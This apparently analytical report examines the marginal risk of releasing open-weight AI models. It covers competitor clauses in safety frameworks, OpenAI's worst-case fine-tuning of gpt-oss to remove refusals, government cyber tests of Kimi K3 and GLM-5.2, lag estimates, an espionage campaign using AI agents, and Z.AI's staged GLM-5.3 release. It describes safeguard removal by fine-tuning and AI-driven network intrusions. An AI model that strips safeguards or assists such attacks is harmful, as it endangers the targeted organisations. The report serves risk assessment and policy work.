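A fixed baseline is probably most useful alongside a current one. A developer that reported +15 against the fixed baseline and +2 against the current one would show how dangerous the ability has become and how little its own restraint would now change. The abstract on pre-AI and post-AI baselines recommends that developers state which kind they use, be more open about risk factors, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it is unacceptably high. The last recommendation is the hardest to follow because no developer can do it alone.

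### When each developer cites the others

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies include their competitors' expected behavior in the baseline, each might behave recklessly partly because it believes the others will.

Suppose two companies have equally capable closed models and no other models exist. An attacker using either model succeeds 12 percent of the time with safeguards and 20 percent of the time without them. Each company expects the other to drop its safeguards, so it calculates that dropping its own would not increase the risk. Both drop them, and the success rate rises by 8 percentage points.

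The reasoning is circular because each company uses the decision it expects from the other to justify its own. If each expected the other to keep its safeguards, each would find that dropping its own added 8 points, and both would keep them. The companies cannot use marginal risk to decide which expectation to hold. Counting only models that are already available would partly solve this problem. The first company to drop its safeguards would then have to accept responsibility for the full 8 points, though the second could still claim to add nothing.

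Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker who spends a career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway because the other mines gave no protection either. Some courts would still hold every operator liable. The analogy shows that a marginal contribution of zero need not excuse anyone, though it does not settle how the law would treat AI companies.

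### Competitor clauses in safety frameworks

Several companies include the comparison with rivals in their safety frameworks, which set out the abilities they consider dangerous and the protection each requires. Williams and colleagues counted 13 organisations with such a framework in October 2025. At least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors.

OpenAI added a section on marginal risk to the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and the change must "not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". OpenAI must also acknowledge the change publicly, share information to support its claim, and keep its own safeguards "at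 a level more protective than the other AI developer".

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, mentioned loosening restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". From October 2024, the company reserved a broader right to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. Its justification was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". This version came closer to the circular reasoning than OpenAI's policy, which requires confirmation, because it allowed Anthropic to respond to what a rival was about to do.

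Version 3.0, in February 2026, reorganised the policy, and version 3.4 keeps the new structure. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from its recommendations for the whole industry, of which it writes, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It also makes "competitor-contingent commitments", intended to keep it in line with the recommendations when it "can be confident that other relevant AI developers are doing the same". Under the old policy, Anthropic could be released from a strict promise if a rival was lax, whereas the stricter promise now takes effect only if rivals are strict too. Some protections, including the existing safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons, do not depend on competitors.

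The policy also requires Risk Reports on the overall danger from Anthropic's models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi thinks these reports are mainly meant to be candid about that danger, even when a model adds little to what competitors already offer.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is less direct. It says that the social value of certain protections "is significantly reduced if not broadly applied" across the industry. The company may adjust its security levels if a model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lowered the company's score for risk tolerance, interpreting the framework as allowing comparisons with competitors to justify deployment.

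Meta included the comparison in the definition of its highest risk level. Under its February 2025 framework, a model is critical only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two equally dangerous models could each enable the scenario, neither is critical, because the scenario could still occur with the other. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the definition in practice.

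### Arguments for and against the clauses

The simplest argument for a competitor clause is that a safeguard prevents little harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, yet it may still inconvenience legitimate customers, delay a product or use up staff time that could go to other safety work. Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful one will lose the ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this has not yet happened. Because the argument is convenient for any company that wants to keep selling its models, there is reason to ask for evidence before relying on it.

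There is also a case for stating the condition openly. GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, judges it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow in practice, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an Anthropic employee points out that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, but concedes that readers could easily have thought the commitments were binding.

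The main argument against the clauses is that a company can rarely know that lowering its safeguards will leave total risk unchanged. According to Williams and colleagues, it would have to establish that the rival's model is as capable as it appears, that the rival's protections are weaker, and that matching them would do no meaningful harm. Rivals may exaggerate their models' abilities in public and keep some protections secret. Even a company's own model can be hard to assess. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them.

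For deliberate misuse, the third claim requires attackers to know about the less protected model and be able to switch to it easily. Suppose most attackers use a chatbot whose safeguards limit their success rate to 12 percent, and they have never heard of a rival that would raise it to 20 percent. If the chatbot's developer weakens its safeguards to match the rival's, their success rate rises to 20 percent, even though the most dangerous model available is no more dangerous than before. The claim also requires that attackers gain nothing from using both models together, which Williams and colleagues consider unlikely because models have different strengths. Their conclusions about these conditions are judgements, and the brief did not go through formal peer review, but a company that invokes a clause would need evidence on each condition.

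Accidents are different, because one developer's recklessness does not offset the risk from another's model. If a chatbot sometimes encourages self-harm, the damage grows with the number of people who use it, whatever other chatbots do. Similarly, if one model has a 1 percent chance of escaping its developer's control and causing a disaster, adding a second model with an independent 1 percent chance raises the chance of at least one disaster to 1.99 percent.

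The clauses can also start a race to the bottom, in which the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer prevents it from setting a new low itself, but it could still follow each time the least careful company lowered its standard. European transport regulation also uses existing systems as a baseline, but does so to stop newcomers from lowering the standard. Its GAMAB principle requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

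Some of the checking is easier when the rival model is open-weight, because a closed developer can download it, test its abilities and see how quickly its safeguards come off. One very capable open-weight release could therefore give several companies grounds to invoke their clauses at once. The argument for doing so is strongest for security against theft, because a thief gains little from stealing a model's weights if equally capable ones are free. Williams and colleagues read the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as permitting comparisons with open models for this purpose, but find it less clear whether it permits them for safeguards against misuse. Those safeguards can still matter after an open-weight model appears, because some attackers will not manage to switch to it.

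## Measuring what a release adds

A developer who claims that a new open-weight model adds little risk needs evidence about the model and about the alternatives. The developer can modify the model as an attacker would and test the result. Researchers can also test whether AI models help untrained people do better at a difficult task. They can estimate how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, or examine attacks in which someone used an open-weight model. None of these methods measures marginal risk directly.

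### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A worst-case evaluation tests what a model can do after a capable adversary has modified it. Developers of earlier open-weight models usually estimated harm from how often the released version refused unsafe requests, but this is a poor measure because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI therefore tried to make the larger of the two models as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes the results.

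The researchers imagined an adversary who had technical expertise, good training equipment, specialist data and a seven-figure computing budget, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Playing that role, they first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it further in each of the two fields, using OpenAI's most effective internal methods, which few real attackers could match. OpenAI kept the modified versions private.

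The researchers compared gpt-oss with the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, in creating a known biological threat. The researchers also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already placed below High. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals to estimate the most help someone could get by evading its safeguards.

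They ran four biology tests of their own. The modified gpt-oss beat the experts' score of about 20 percent on long written questions about biological threats, while the released version scored zero because it refused to answer. The modified model did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 by one point on practical knowledge that textbooks tend to omit, but scored lower than o3 on the other three tests.

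The modified gpt-oss clearly beat the three other open-weight models only at troubleshooting experiments, and the unmodified gpt-oss beat them there too. The modified version was about level with Kimi K2 on practical knowledge, slightly ahead of DeepSeek on finding errors, and indistinguishable from all three on the long questions. SecureBio, a nonprofit, ran further tests in which the modified model performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek with web browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include them.

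In cybersecurity, the extra training barely improved the model. On professional-level puzzles from hacking competitions, the gain was within the margin of error, and the model still scored below o3. In simulated networks, where a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish, every model scored zero without hints. Most of the failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 percent of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private machine when searching public code for flaws, but would probably attract attention by making them on a live system.

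OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the modified model did not reach High in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The researchers judged that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without substantially advancing what open-weight models could do. Their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

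The study compared gpt-oss at its most dangerous with rival open-weight models that OpenAI had not modified in the same way. A determined attacker could have improved those rivals too, so the comparison exaggerates what gpt-oss added. But OpenAI used fairly little training data and basic tools, so a better-equipped adversary might have made gpt-oss more capable than OpenAI did. The finding of a small marginal risk is therefore better supported than the finding that the model was below OpenAI's High threshold. Both findings also depend on test scores, mostly from harmless tasks that stand in for dangerous ones, and OpenAI set the threshold and assessed its own model against it.

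The researchers acknowledged that small increases can add up over a series of releases. They also thought that even small open-weight models might eventually reach High at the current pace of progress.

### How governments tested later releases

Paskov and colleagues proposed four testing standards and found that most model families met none of them, which suggests that few developers have been as thorough. Much of the public evidence on later releases comes instead from two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

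CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and found it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though behind the leading American ones. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but well behind the strongest closed American models.

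These tests mainly compare ability and are not designed to reproduce OpenAI's attempt to find the worst case. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, published in July 2026, covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI did not specially adapt either model and thinks its results slightly underestimate what the models can do. For cyberattacks, however, refusals made little difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a few tasks, mainly in one category, and complied when the testers tried again.

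The test of Kimi K3 came closest in time to the release decision. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published their joint results on 23 July, when Moonshot still planned to release the weights by 27 July. They compared Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June, and with the strongest closed models, whose safeguards they had switched off.

One test measured how far a model gets in turning known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

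Another test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the best closed models reached between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had done this in earlier tests, the most capable of them in six or seven attempts out of ten.

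The relevant comparison for the release is with GLM-5.2, which people could already download, and Kimi K3 was a real advance over it. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They called the assessment preliminary because the model's overall cyber score came from a single set of 41 tasks, and the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. They did not test biology, and they tested the model as Moonshot served it, so a modified version might do better.

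### A laboratory trial with novices

Uplift is the measured gain in a person's success at a harmful task when a model helps. Testing the model without a user cannot establish uplift. Leading models outperform experts on some written tests about laboratory work, but a beginner using one may not know what to ask and may spoil an experiment even with good instructions.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a study of uplift in a physical laboratory, which randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with only the internet. The tasks came from synthetic biology, where the same skills have both harmless and dangerous uses. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and independent assessors judged the results. The few earlier hands-on studies had at most ten participants or covered only short tasks.

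Among participants, 5.2 percent of those with language models succeeded at the full procedure, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. If the two groups were about equal in size, these figures represent four people and five people, so one more success in the language-model group would have made the rates almost identical.

With so few successes, the trial could miss a sizeable effect. Based on a rough 95 percent margin of error, the true difference could be anywhere from 9 percentage points in favour of the internet to 6 points in favour of the models. A 6-point gain would nearly double the success rate. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times the trial's group size, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent.

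The researchers also combined the results of the individual tasks, where successes were more common. They estimated that language models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with a reduction, no effect, or more than a doubling. They did this analysis after seeing the data, which makes it weaker evidence than one planned beforehand.

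Even a 1.4-fold gain would matter if real, because a dangerous project consists of many tasks in sequence. With that gain on each of two independent tasks, a person would be 1.96 times as likely to complete both. The results for the full procedure show no such gain, but they are too imprecise to rule one out. The trial is good evidence that language models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, since about 95 percent of the people who had them failed. It cannot show whether models helped a small number of people who were already close to succeeding.

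The trial also compared language models with the internet, so its result concerns AI as a whole, not the publication of any one model. It did not include trained biologists. Models have improved considerably since mid-2025, and repeating the trial with current ones could produce a different result.

### How lag is calculated

Lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. During this time, anyone who wants the capability has to go through a provider with safeguards, and defenders can prepare for its arrival in open-weight models. Estimates for 2026 range from about three to eight months, partly because researchers calculate lag differently.

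In May 2026, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were four months behind the leading models. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score for general ability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The time since that date is the lag for that day, and Epoch averaged the daily lags.

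The estimated lag depends heavily on what counts as "significantly better". Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's actual score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, above OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18 November 2025 (153.5). By score alone, it had caught up with the frontier as it stood just before Gemini 3 Pro's release, about five months earlier. But the uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6's score is 148.4 to 159.3, so the 5 percent rule may match it with a later model.

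AISI calculates lag by finding the closed model that performs most like the open-weight one and comparing their release dates. It used 70 short cyber tasks, some that a person with a general technical background could do and others that require more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed similarly to Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

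The gap was wider in simulated attacks on whole networks. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading cyber model even when it was new. AISI gives these results less weight because it had few networks to test on. A model may also stall in a long attack because it loses track of the plan, even if it has the necessary cyber skills.

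CAISI's method resembles the way examiners compare students who have answered different questions. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, assuming that a model solves a task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it. CAISI then compares the open-weight model's ability with those of earlier American models. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which puts it about eight months behind.

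DeepSeek's own results placed the same model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the difference between these results and CAISI's. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that are not public. On a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model, scored 96. On a private test of converting programs from one language to another, they scored 44 and 78. The same model can therefore appear two, five or eight months behind, depending on who selects the tests.

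Private tests tend to show a wider gap than public ones, possibly because developers of open-weight models train harder for the public tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, suggests that public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because researchers often run open-weight models through outside hosts to protect private questions, and some hosts may serve degraded versions of the models.

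An open-weight model can also lag by only a few months and still be much less capable than the best closed model. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares models on a general index from the company Artificial Analysis. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51, and the earliest closed model to reach that score, GPT-5.4, was 3.4 months older. But the best closed model in the same data, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag doesn't measure how long an open-weight model will take to reach that score.

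AISI similarly cautions that open-weight models may not match closed models' recent jumps in cyber ability as quickly as they matched earlier progress. It measured a gap of four to seven months between GLM-5.2 and closed models, narrower than the six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. But the closed models it matched with GLM-5.2 all came out before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen.

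In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind the closed frontier on a version of its index that measures cyber ability. This is the most recent estimate, and it is longer than AISI's figure for short tasks. The two organisations use different tests, so the difference does not show that the gap has widened since July.

| Source | Open-weight models | What it measured | Lag |
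|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average; 6 under the stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including cyber | About 8 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 3.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
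| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Simulated network attack | More than 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |

For cyberattacks, a lag of four to eight months is a reasonable working range, with the longer figures better suited to long attacks that a model carries out alone. These sources contain no comparable estimate for biology, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields. The lag is also longer for people who rely on their own hardware. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

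On the general index, OpenAI's o3, a leading closed model of spring 2025, scores 147.3, and Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released with open weights in January 2026, scores 148.2. People can now download models with about the same general ability as those the novices in the laboratory trial could have used, although the index does not specifically measure help with laboratory work.

A model well behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Epoch reported in late October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. Such attacks endanger users still waiting for the update, even if a closed model could have produced them half a year earlier.

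### Attacks with a DeepSeek model

The security company CrowdStrike reported on 29 October 2026 that a Chinese-linked espionage group it calls Vapor Panda had used AI agents against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) lists foreign ministries, American defence and semiconductor companies, and telecom providers among the targets. The activity began on 17 October and covered 11 days. The group used ARTEX, a program that lets a language model plan an intrusion and operate hacking tools. It ran ARTEX mostly on a DeepSeek model, and also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

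CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers were active inside nine organisations after breaking in. It told the news site CyberScoop that they had compromised about 140 targets, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) repeats. That total includes cases where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the intrusion succeeded.

Either figure is enough to show that the group used the model. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no confirmed case of attackers using open models to find vulnerabilities, and they based their low estimate of marginal risk partly on that. Breaking into networks is broader than finding flaws in code, but an assessor can no longer cite a general absence of known attacks. Added harm is harder to establish, because an assessor has to estimate what the group would have done without AI and what it would have done with other AI models.

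There is fairly good evidence that AI as a whole made a difference. A CrowdStrike executive told CyberScoop that a person typing commands manages up to 40 an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes a passage in which CrowdStrike inferred that the agents probably let one operator attack more targets at once than manual work would allow. VAPOR PANDA had never been seen using AI tools before, and its range of targets grew when it started.

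But a faster attack is not necessarily a more successful one. The techniques were familiar, and a human operator stepped in at important points. In the attack on a Greek government body, the operator supplied login keys from a 2022 copy of the mail server's directory, and the organisation had probably never changed those keys. A skilled hacker with the same keys might also have got in, though more slowly. CrowdStrike's figures do not include an estimate of how many organisations the group would have breached by hand in the same 11 days.

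It is less clear whether open weights contributed anything. The press accounts do not establish whether the group downloaded a DeepSeek model or paid for a hosted service. If it used DeepSeek's own service, it could have run the same attacks even if DeepSeek had never published the weights. If it ran a private copy, it still may not have needed one. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that the program's documentation suggests it also works with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The security company Deepwatch describes another campaign, against targets in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan, in which attackers combined DeepSeek V4 Pro with Anthropic's closed Claude Code.

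Price may be one reason to choose DeepSeek. In one intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. In its simulated networks, AISI paid about $85 per 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, and estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. At those rates, 1.4 billion tokens would cost about $1,190 with Claude and $17 with DeepSeek. A state-backed group can easily afford either, but the difference could matter to a lone criminal attacking hundreds of targets.

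Safeguards may matter more than price. If the group ran a private copy, no provider could close its account, so the open weights added whatever the group gained by avoiding interruptions. To measure that gain, an investigator would need to know how often closed providers detect such customers and how quickly those customers return under another name.

Other campaigns leave the same uncertainty. Kaspersky, another security company, described Chinese-speaking attackers who controlled administrator accounts at educational institutions three to four days after installing an AI agent, but Help Net Security's coverage does not identify the model. CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that it had observed about 45 attacks with AI agents in September and 126 so far in October. The count does not separate open-weight from closed models, so the increase could come from better models of either kind, from the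 spread of ARTEX, or from investigators getting better at recognising such attacks.

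## How assessments enter release decisions

A developer with a finished model has to publish the weights, delay them or keep them private, however uncertain the estimate of marginal risk is. OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss was fairly easy once the company had tested the modified model and judged it to be below its High threshold. The decision is harder when a model comes close to a threshold. A closed provider can then add filters and account checks and still sell access to the model, but those protections don't bind people who download the weights and run the model themselves.

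Tse and colleagues deal with this case in their framework for Concordia AI and Z.AI. The framework covers only open-weight models whose dangerous abilities approach or match those of the best models, so developers of weaker models do not face extra work. Z.AI publishes such models, and three of the eight named contributors work there. The company therefore helped write the standard for its own releases, and under that standard the developer makes the final decision.

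### Four dimensions and one threshold

The framework takes its red and yellow lines from a more general framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. A red line is an unacceptable outcome in a field such as cyberattacks or biological threats. A yellow line is an early warning that the developer needs stronger protections. Tse and colleagues use four dimensions to judge how much earlier an open-weight developer should act.

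*Deployment environment* means the setting in which people use the model, including the industry, the law and whoever supervises its use. The provider of a closed model can impose similar conditions on all its customers. Once the weights are public, someone can build the model into a hospital's software or run it at home with no supervision, so the developer has to plan for the most permissive setting.

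*Threat source* means whoever or whatever could cause the harm. Among people, the framework distinguishes ordinary users who rely on published tricks, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams that can retrain the whole model, and actors with resources comparable to the original developer's. An open release gives all of them access at once, and they can build on each other's work. For example, a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download, so an assessment has to consider more than whether a typical user could modify the model.

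*Enabling capability* is what the model can do after a well-resourced actor has modified it. OpenAI tried to measure this for gpt-oss. The most important abilities are bottlenecks, without which a harmful project would fail.

*Societal resilience* is a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Sources of resilience include DNA suppliers that check orders for dangerous sequences and software that detects network intrusions. Open weights can improve resilience by giving defenders a model they can adapt and run themselves.

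A model crosses the threshold when the combined risk from its environment, threat sources and capability exceeds what society can absorb. No formula determines this, so Tse and colleagues recommend "a holistic judgment". Two reviewers could therefore agree about each dimension and still disagree about whether to release the model. The same model can be acceptable in a well-prepared society and unacceptable in a less prepared one. Since people can download it almost anywhere, the developer has to decide which society's resilience to count, and the cautious choice is to use the least resilient.

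The framework leaves out scenarios in which AI escapes human control, because its contributors found no substantial evidence that open release makes these worse than closed release does.

### Levels of scrutiny and the three zones

The amount of checking before a release depends on how the model compares with the closed frontier, meaning the best closed models.

| Position of the open-weight model | Recommended scrutiny |
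|---|---|
| Above the closed frontier | The most intensive testing, an outside audit, and continuous monitoring after release |
| About level with it | Standard evaluations and shared safety guidance |
| Well below it | Simplified evaluation and self-governance by the community and industry |

This concentrates effort on the releases likely to add most. But a model can receive less scrutiny without being less dangerous, because newer models are more capable. For example, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February 2026 on AISI's short cyber tasks, but newer closed models were well ahead by the time Z.AI released GLM-5.2 in June. The same open-weight model would have needed more scrutiny in February than in June. The red lines partly protect against this because they do not depend on what other developers have released.

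After testing, the developer puts the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone modifies the model maliciously | Publish the weights with documentation, and watch for reports of harm |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with protections by the developer and hosting sites | Release in stages, limit access to approved users, or offer an API while evaluating the release of the weights |
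| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate again |

The yellow zone is the hardest to apply to open weights. A closed provider can keep a yellow model behind identity checks and filters indefinitely, but an open developer loses those controls when it publishes the weights. The main remaining safeguard is refusal training, which fine-tuning can undo. Researchers have also tried to remove dangerous knowledge from models, but Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods.

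A yellow model should therefore reach full release only if something changes, such as the developer removing a dangerous ability, defenders repairing the weaknesses that the model exploits, or better tests showing that the risk was lower than feared. A delay is useful if it allows time for such a change. If reviewers move a model to the red zone after its release, they have to rely on hosting sites and defenders, because the weights are already public.

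Cumulative risk makes the decision harder still, since a series of green releases can add up to a large increase.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. The company built GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further, mainly to improve its coding. According to the model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model's cyber ability "developed faster than we expected".

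Z.AI's own tests show the areas in which the danger had increased. The table compares GLM-5.3 with Kimi K3, which people could already download, and with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted organisations.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding flaws and confirming them | 84.5% | 80.0% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: turning flaws into attacks | 54.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% |

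GLM-5.3 scored 4.5 percentage points higher than Kimi K3 at finding flaws and 22.2 points higher at exploiting them. It was slightly above the closed frontier on one test and well below it on the other, so how much scrutiny it needs depends on which test the reviewer considers more important. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that nobody had independently verified Z.AI's results. However, Z.AI's ExploitBench scores for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 match those the American and British institutes published in July.

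Z.AI gave access to GLM-5.3 in stages. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes a programme that gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. According to KrASIA, a business news site, Z.AI initially limited the most sensitive cyber functions to these partners and to verified users. Ordinary customers could already use the hosted model. DataNorth's *Z.ai releases GLM-5.3* (2026) reported that every tier of Z.AI's coding subscription, which started at $18 a month, supported GLM-5.3, and that requests for two older models went to it automatically. During these two weeks, outsiders could not yet download the model.

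Z.AI promised to release the weights around 28 August and later published them. Tse and colleagues present the release as an example of good practice, writing that vetted partners evaluated the model first, that broader access followed, and that Z.AI published the weights only after completing the safety evaluations. Their cited source is Z.AI's post of 14 August, which was written too early to show that the company had finished those evaluations. The model card describes the capability tests in detail but gives no results from the safety review, so a reader cannot tell what finding would have stopped the release.

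Z.AI said, according to Reuters, that it had added safeguards that screen risky requests, monitor the model's work and train it to reject malicious tasks. Only the effect of the training is part of the weights. The company acknowledged in its announcement that it could not control how people modified or used the model after publication. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic later tested GLM-5.3 and found that relatively simple techniques could get past its safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and has argued for controls on open models, but its finding agrees with most earlier research on how easily people can remove refusals.

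The licence leaves Z.AI a little control. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, a company that sells access to models must pass a Z.AI security review before commercial use if it and its affiliates have combined revenue above $10 billion over twelve months. This covers the largest cloud companies, which already have security departments, but not a small host with lax monitoring or a criminal with a private copy.

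The delay also did not cover the whole model family. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Z.AI had released the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, while the main model's weights were still due. The article contrasts Z.AI's temporary restriction with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register for their most capable cyber models and have set no date for lifting the requirement.

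Two weeks could still have helped defenders. Z.AI said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and it offered to scan open-source projects for more. Each flaw a project fixed before the weights came out was one fewer for attackers to exploit. But two weeks is a short time for volunteers to write fixes and get users to install them.

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety publicly as a reason to delay releasing weights. He also gave feedback on the framework that Concordia wrote with Z.AI, so he is not an independent judge of Z.AI. The delay still set a precedent that other developers can follow. The delay resembles the framework's treatment of a yellow model, but the public evidence does not show what made full release acceptable two weeks later.

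### Government rules for open weights

Governments have mostly left release decisions to developers. In its 2024 report, NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions later. It advised the US government to collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds, and act if models crossed them. That advice was based on the models of 2024, and it depended on the government noticing a dangerous capability soon enough to respond.

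In June 2026 President Trump signed an order for a voluntary programme in which companies submit their most advanced models for government testing before release. Officials described the details to AI companies on 4 August. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that the programme would cover only closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* adds that Chinese open-weight models would also be exempt. Both accounts come from unnamed people familiar with the matter, and the White House had not published the framework. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) says the exemption applies "at least for now", and Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) says exempt models might face review after a leap in capability.

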